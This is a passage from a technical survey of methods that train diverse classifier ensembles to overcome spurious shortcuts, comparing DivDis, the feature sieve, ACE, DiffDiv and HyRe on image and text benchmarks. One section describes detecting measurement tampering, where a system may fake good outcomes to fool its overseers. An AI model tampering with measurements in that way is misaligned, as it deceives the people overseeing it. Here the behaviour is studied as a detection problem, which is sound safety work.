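Ten networks with two heads each give 20 heads to choose from, and the best of these did much better on Waterbirds than the best of five heads on a single, less suitable network. The 20 heads may have been more varied than heads forced to differ within one network, because they came from networks with different biases. Benoit and colleagues suggest using different architectures and pretraining methods within one ensemble.

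### Benchmarks with one known proxy

Extra heads usually added little, but two heads can achieve a lot. The clearest example is from Lee and colleagues. On fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4%, an ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, and their version of the gradient method reached 33.4% with two networks. On sentence pairs where negation words always accompanied a contradiction in training, two DivDis heads reached 71.5% and ordinary training reached 22.8%.

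Two heads are a natural choice for these benchmarks because each benchmark has a label and a single planted proxy, such as bird and background or contradiction and negation. One head can use the proxy, and the other only has to find another feature that predicts the label. If the intended feature is the next one the network would learn, its rank is 2 and a third head is unnecessary. Lee and colleagues used two heads in all their main experiments on real images and text, so those results provide little evidence about intended features with many simpler proxies.

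The intended feature may have rank 1. Lee and colleagues made four data sets from photographs of faces, each with a different pair of attributes as label and proxy. When the label was heavy makeup and the proxy was big lips, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for DivDis and 23.0% for ordinary training. When the label was wavy hair and the proxy was high cheekbones, DivDis reached 67.1%, but ordinary training reached 71.9%. Hair may already have been easier for the network to learn than cheekbones, which would explain why training two heads to differ lowered accuracy.

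A single planted proxy does not fully explain why extra heads failed to help in the experiments of Benoit and colleagues. If the second head had learned to recognize birds well, a third head could have improved little. But the best head was right only about half the time on the worst group, and adding three more heads did not raise that accuracy. The problem was probably more that the network and loss together made the intended feature hard for new heads to learn than that there were too few heads.

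Differences in set-up also complicate the comparison. With two heads and a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' experiments and 70.5% in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. Benoit and colleagues turned off the random alterations of training images that DivDis normally uses, and they used a different version of the data set. This 12-point gap is larger than any change either group reported from adding a few heads on Waterbirds.

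Lee and colleagues used far more than two heads only in their test with points in a square, where 20 linear heads spread over all the boundaries that fit the training data. The heads covered this space well, but it is very small, because a single angle between 0° and 90° describes each boundary. If 20 boundaries are evenly spaced, every possible boundary is within 2.4° of one of them and labels at most about 2% of the square differently. If a rule depended on three such angles, the same spacing would take 20³, or 8,000, heads.

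The collages are therefore the most relevant of these tests for a complex intended feature, although they too have a fixed number of cues. Accuracy on a feature of rank 4 rises as K grows, but the collages don't test the same feature with 10 or 50 simpler proxies. To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of planted proxies and the number of heads separately, and retune the weight on diversity each time.

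## Ways to reach a complex feature with fewer heads

If each new head learned the next simplest feature, an ensemble would need as many heads as the intended feature's rank in order of simplicity. Designers can lower that rank by removing some of the simpler proxies. They can also waste fewer heads on copies and mixtures, which brings the number of heads closer to the rank but not below it. Most methods for doing either need outside information, such as varied unlabeled data or a few labels from the new conditions.

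### Erasing simple features during training

In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) train a single network and repeatedly erase the features it learns most easily. They assume that a network computes simple features in its early layers and complex ones later, so they attach a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps.

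In one step, the auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from whatever that layer already contains. Its training signal does not reach the main network, so it cannot create new features there. In the other step, the researchers freeze the auxiliary classifier and adjust the layers below it until it can no longer tell the classes apart. With n classes, this forgetting loss is

F = −(1/n) Σ log p(y),

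where p(y) is the auxiliary classifier's probability for class y. With two classes, the loss is 2.31 if the auxiliary classifier is 99% sure of its answer and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at 50%. The main network keeps learning the labels throughout, so it has to find features that the auxiliary classifier cannot read.

One sieve could in principle remove many proxies. Once the background is gone, the auxiliary classifier learns the next easiest feature, and the next forgetting step erases it. This repeats until no feature is left that such a small classifier can use. If this removed nine proxies and nothing else, an intended feature of rank 10 would have rank 1 for the main network, and one head would be enough. But Tiwari and Shenoy's controlled tests contain only two features each.

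The sieve worked almost perfectly on coloured digits, where colour and shape both matched every training label. When colour was randomized, the network was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% after ordinary training. On images that combine a digit with a car or truck, the sieve raised accuracy with the digit randomized only from 58.1% to 62.4%. The network had stopped using the digit, since its accuracy was about chance (48.9%) when the vehicle was randomized instead. Erasing the simple feature therefore did not guarantee that the network learned the complex one.

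The results on ordinary photographs are stronger. On the photos of climbing and other activities that Teney and colleagues also used, the sieve reached 72.1%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. The best of Teney and colleagues' diverse classifiers reached 67.1%, but with a different network. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using a fifth of the test photos. When they used only training photos instead, the sieve reached 65.8% and ordinary training 35.3%. The training photos all have the usual backgrounds, so they could not have shown that the background was the wrong feature.

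The sieve can erase the intended feature. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature is sometimes the best predictor, and they rely on validation data to decide when it is. In the controlled tests, they randomized either the digit or the vehicle in the validation images and chose the settings that performed best. When the digit was the intended feature, the network kept it and reached 99.8%. The validation images were therefore still needed to identify the intended feature, but earlier in the process. If they contain the same complete correlation as the training data, they can't reveal that the sieve has erased the intended feature.

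Reducing the number of heads this way also takes extra training runs for tuning. The researchers considered nine depths and three positions for the auxiliary classifier and nine intervals between forgetting steps, which gives 243 combinations, not counting the two loss weights they also tuned. Trying even a few dozen of these means training as many networks as a large ensemble contains, although the designers keep only one.

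### Ruling out meaningless differences

The gradient method of Teney and colleagues needed many networks largely because different networks could use different pixels of the same digit. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes a follow-up that makes such duplicates harder to learn. It relies on the fact that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. This part is often called the data manifold. A collage has 256 pixels, but by the paper's estimate, collages vary in only about 24 independent ways. A network that depends on a single pixel of a digit therefore responds to a change that rarely occurs on its own.

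The researchers first use unlabeled images to build a model of how images vary. During training, they project each network's input gradient onto the directions that this model allows, and penalize the part that is left over:

‖ proj(∇g) − ∇g ‖².

They also replace the dot product of two gradients with the squared cosine of the angle between them. The dot product rewarded opposed gradients such as (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which scored −4. The squared cosine is 0.64 for that pair and 0 for perpendicular gradients, so opposed gradients are no longer rewarded.

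After this training, an optional step turns off both penalties and fine-tunes each network on only the pixels to which it responded more strongly than the other networks did. The table shows the best network's accuracy on two of the four collage cues and the average over all four.

| Training | Networks | House number | Photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product penalty | 8 | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
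| Dot-product penalty | 128 | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 1,024 | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | – | 92.4% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Eight networks with the manifold penalty did about as well on the photograph as 128 without it. After fine-tuning, they achieved 94% of the possible gain over guessing, while 96 networks trained with the original method achieved 63%. The study reports that four networks were enough for high accuracy on all four cues. The photograph has rank 4, so this would match the ideal of one network per rank.

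The manifold also limits how many networks can differ in this way. A 24-dimensional space has room for at most 24 mutually perpendicular directions, and the results broke down beyond 24 networks. On the cancer-detection images, which vary in about 12 ways by the same kind of estimate, improvement stopped at about 10 to 14 classifiers. The best of 12 classifiers on a frozen backbone reached 81.6% with the manifold constraint and 74.6% without it, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

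This method shortens the search without changing which features are simple. Unlike the original, it needs unlabeled data. For the collages, the researchers built their model of the manifold from the training and test images together, so it included all combinations of the four pictures. They also assumed oracle selection.

Collages also suit the method because each cue has its own pixels. The fine-tuning step assigns each pixel to one network, so it would separate an object's colour from its shape much less cleanly. The method could also miss a faint intended feature. One version of the manifold model kept 24 directions, which covered about 85% of the variation between collages. A model like this might well leave out a hairline fracture in an X-ray, and the penalty would then discourage networks from using the fracture.

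### Disagreeing on only some of the inputs

D-BAT and DivDis each work best at one rate of disagreement on the unlabeled data, and Benoit and colleagues found that extra heads do not make up for the wrong rate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a method, ACE, in which designers specify only a lower bound on the share of unlabeled inputs where the intended feature and the proxy differ.

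Suppose there are two heads, 100 unlabeled photos and a minimum of 10%. For each photo, ACE multiplies head 1's probability for "camel" by head 2's probability for "cow". It takes the five photos with the highest products and trains head 1 to answer "camel" and head 2 to answer "cow" on them. It does the same for another five photos with the answers reversed. The other 90 photos have no effect in that step, so ACE strengthens the heads' disagreement only on the photos where they already disagree most.

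A correct pair of heads can therefore reach the lowest possible loss whether the features differ on 10% of the photos or on all of them, as long as the minimum is met in both directions. ACE also removes D-BAT's preference for the reversal rule in the three-cue example, because cue b and the reversal rule both contradict cue a often enough to get the same loss. The network's simplicity bias can then favour b. Daniels and colleagues do not discuss this case, and each of their experiments involves only two known features.

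ACE's results in those experiments depended heavily on the chosen minimum. Across six data sets with complete correlation, ACE with a minimum of 50% beat the other methods when the features differed on at least half of the unlabeled inputs, but it did poorly when they differed on fewer. A minimum of 10% worked best when they differed on 10%. On the standard version of Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with the higher minimum and 53.9% with the lower one. That 17-point difference is much larger than ACE's best lead over DivDis, which reached 67.7%.

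Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several minimums and taking the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This requires no labels from the new conditions, but they used such labels to decide how large a rise counts as noticeable. They call the rule somewhat ad hoc.

ACE makes two heads more reliable but does not obviously help with ten. Its general form searches for inputs that match every pattern of answers in which at least two heads differ. With K heads and two classes, there are 2ᴷ − 2 such patterns, which is 2 for two heads, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten, so a hundred photos cannot contain all the patterns for ten heads. A variant pools the patterns so that they don't all have to occur, but it still cannot distinguish cue c from the parity of a, b and c, because either one, combined with a and b, produces all the patterns equally often.

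Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on language models, in a task that resembles the diamond in the vault. A model is given a description of a series of events and predicts whether several measurements will all indicate a good outcome. The measurements are accurate in the trusted data, but someone may have tampered with them in the untrusted data, where about 10% of the cases are fake positives. The intended feature is the real outcome, and the proxy is the measured outcome.

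The researchers fine-tuned models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters and measured how well they separated real good outcomes from fake ones. On the diamond data set, ACE's AUC was within 0.01 of the best method's 0.985. On generated stories, ACE beat DivDis and the baselines by a wide margin but did not beat the best method's 0.961. That method looks for traces of tampering with individual measurements, while ACE treated the untrusted data as unlabeled, so ACE might still work if a system tampered without leaving such traces.

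In this task, the designers also knew which way the heads would disagree. Tampering can make a bad outcome look good, but here it never happened when the outcome was good. When the heads disagree, the intended head must be the one that answers "bad", so choosing it requires no extra labels. Few tasks have this asymmetry. Even with it, a head could learn to answer "bad" for an irrelevant reason, such as a story being harder than the training stories. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations.

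### Generating the unlabeled images

All these methods need images in which the features predict different labels, and such images may be hard to collect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* proposes generating them. Its method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model (a model that learns to turn random noise into images) on the same fully correlated data as the classifiers. The classifiers then learn the labels from the real images while learning to disagree with each other on about 3,000 generated ones.

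This works only because the diffusion model copies its training data imperfectly. If every heart in the data is one colour, a perfect copy would never draw a heart in another colour. In the experiments, models early in training produced many new combinations of features but poor images, while models late in training produced good images with the old combinations. Partway through training, they produced recognizable images that still combined the features in new ways. The best stopping point was after about 100 passes through the data for coloured shapes, but 800 and 1,200 for two sets of faces.

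The generated images made the networks' outputs differ nearly as much as real images with mixed features did, by general measures of diversity. But few of the networks changed the feature they used. In ensembles of 100 networks, at most 11% stopped relying mainly on colour in the set of shapes. On the two sets of faces, at most 23% stopped relying on ethnicity and at most 9% on pale skin. With real images, the maximums were 16%, 38% and 14%.

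Most of the networks that stopped using colour used the size of the shapes instead. No more than 2% relied mainly on shape, and no more than 2% on orientation. Average accuracy on data like the training data also fell from 100% to between 76% and 92%, so some networks became different by fitting the labels less well. With DiffDiv, designers don't have to collect images, but it still needed about 50 networks to produce one that relied mainly on a less accessible feature.

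*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) also proposes a way to train models to disagree without a separate set of unlabeled images. Whatever the source of the disagreement, the training images alone are not enough to determine which features will stop occurring together later. A diffusion model can generate images with other combinations of features, but which combinations it produces depends on its own biases. If none of its images separate the intended feature from a proxy, they do not help the heads.

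### Mixing heads instead of choosing one

So far, coverage has meant that at least one head implements the intended feature. A weaker condition may be enough if the designers can combine heads. Take the two heads with gradients (2, −1) and (−1, 2), where the first number is the weight on scenery and the second the weight on the animal's shape. Neither head is clean, but one third of the first plus two thirds of the second gives

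⅓ (2, −1) + ⅔ (−1, 2) = (0, 1),

which is the pure shape rule.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, combine heads in this way with a method called HyRe. They attach up to 100 small heads to a shared backbone. Each head's output includes that of a small random network which stays fixed during training, so the heads remain different without any diversity loss. Once a few labeled examples from the new conditions are available, HyRe gives head k the weight

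w(k) ∝ exp(−number of mistakes on those examples)

and predicts with the weighted average of all the heads. A head with two mistakes counts about 20 times as much as one with five.

The main tests use reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. The table gives accuracy on a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. HyRe used ten labels from each of the benchmark's data sets, while the last two columns assume the test labels are known.

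| Reward model | Equal weights | HyRe, 10 labels | Best single head | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.1% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The best mixture beat the best head by 0.8 to 1.4 points. It could hardly do worse, since putting all the weight on one head also counts as a mixture. With 100 weights to adjust, some of the gain may also be luck on the test set. Better evidence that mixing helps comes from an experiment that changed only how sharply the weights responded to mistakes. With 20 labels, putting nearly all the weight on one head gave 92.9%, and the normal setting gave 93.7%.

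Even with mixing, larger ensembles were more accurate. With 20 labels, average accuracy rose from 90.9% with 5 heads to 93.0% with 25 and 93.7% with 100. If each head is a linear combination of m cues, mixing probably doesn't greatly reduce the number of heads needed, because recovering every cue still takes at least m heads. Fewer cannot span m dimensions. But the heads no longer have to isolate one cue each, so mixing mostly helps when training produces heads that combine several cues.

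HyRe's weights also cannot be negative. If one head uses scenery alone, (1, 0), and another uses scenery and shape equally, (0.5, 0.5), every mixture of the two gives scenery at least as much weight as shape. Subtracting half of the first head from the second would isolate shape, but that requires a negative weight. HyRe also sets each head's weight according to that head's own mistakes instead of searching for the best combination. With enough labels, nearly all the weight goes to the best individual heads. The label bound that Lee and colleagues proved for DivDis covers choosing one head, so it does not show how many labels it takes to find a good mixture.

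Lee, Williams and colleagues tested HyRe on artificial data with complete correlation. Each training input had five numbers, all positive in one class and all negative in the other, so every number predicted the label. The intended rule was a random linear boundary, and the new inputs mixed positive and negative values freely. HyRe did better than fine-tuning the network when there were few labels for these inputs, but fine-tuning did better when there were more. The five numbers were equally simple, so this test does not show that HyRe's heads would learn a complex feature when simpler ones also predict the label.

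When the source of the photographs or text changed between training and testing, HyRe raised accuracy on cancer-detection images from 71.5% to 75.2%, but did no better than weighting the heads equally on four other data sets. The researchers suspect that no mixture of the heads could produce the intended behaviour. For example, if all the heads rely on the background, any mixture of them will also classify by background.

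### Removing proxies with data from several sources

Designers can also change the training data so that fewer proxies fit it. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photos and 90% of another's, the best weight for the background is 1.39 in the first country and 2.20 in the second, by the voting formula that Alavi uses. The best weight for the animal's shape is the same in both. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the cow example, looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every data source.

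Adding data sources could lower the intended feature's rank quickly. Suppose 20 proxies are simpler than the intended feature, and each new source changes the reliability of half the proxies that were still stable. After five new sources, an average of about 0.6 stable proxies remain (20 / 32), so the intended feature's average rank falls from 21 to about 1.6. Without the new sources, a diverse ensemble would need 21 heads to reach the intended feature, even with a perfect search.

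The calculation assumes that the sources differ in ways that affect the proxies, and that training fully uses these differences. The first assumption matters because a proxy that behaves the same way in every source can be impossible to tell from a stable feature, as the 2026 study *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* shows. Small differences are also hard to detect. Even for a known proxy, distinguishing a reliability of 80% from one of 90% with a gap of two standard errors takes about 100 labeled photos from each source, and distinguishing 95% from 96% takes about 3,400.

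Existing methods do not reliably exploit even large differences between training environments. In Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison on animals photographed in new settings, ordinary training reached 75.9%, invariant risk minimization 59.2%, and another method that compares training environments 74.3%. On the cancer-detection images from several hospitals, Lee, Williams and colleagues list 70.3% for ordinary training and 64.2% for invariant risk minimization. Among methods that used the hospital labels, the best reached 77.1% by blending selected training images.

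Collecting examples that break the correlation is more direct. Under the compression account, a complex rule adds more description length than it saves while a simple proxy fits every label, but it can save more than it adds once there are exceptions. However, the designers have to know which proxy to break, and Li and colleagues found that suppressing one known proxy can increase reliance on another. Varied sources can weaken even proxies nobody has thought of.

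### Changing the learner's bias

A feature's rank depends on the learner as well as the data, so a different network may find the intended feature with fewer heads. In experiments by Benoit and colleagues, pretraining and architecture made far more difference than a few extra heads. It is hard to know which change will help.

One possibility is to weaken simplicity bias in general. In the earlier illustration, each feature was ten times less likely to be learned than the one before it, and a 95% chance of learning the feature of rank 4 took 3,328 runs. If each feature is only half as likely as the one before, 47 runs are enough. This also makes a simple intended feature harder to learn, because the chance that a run learns the feature of rank 1 falls from 90% to 50%. More complex features still need many runs, with a feature of rank 10 taking 3,067.

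A weaker bias would also make diverse heads more likely to learn parities instead of single cues, so changing the order of the features is more promising than treating them all alike. For example, networks that can use only small patches of an image cannot rely on its large-scale layout, but such restrictions can easily exclude the wrong features. In Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison, a network of this kind reached 67.7% accuracy on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary network. On photos chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them, it reached 18.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary network.

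An automated search can look for a better architecture without anyone guessing the right restriction. On the animals in new settings, a search that favoured architectures that were accurate under changed conditions produced a network with 88.7% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the feature sieve and 75.9% for ordinary training. Another method that Tiwari and Shenoy describe takes the opposite approach and builds a preference for simple explanations into the network. Both can be reasonable, because the intended feature is complex in some tasks and simple in others.
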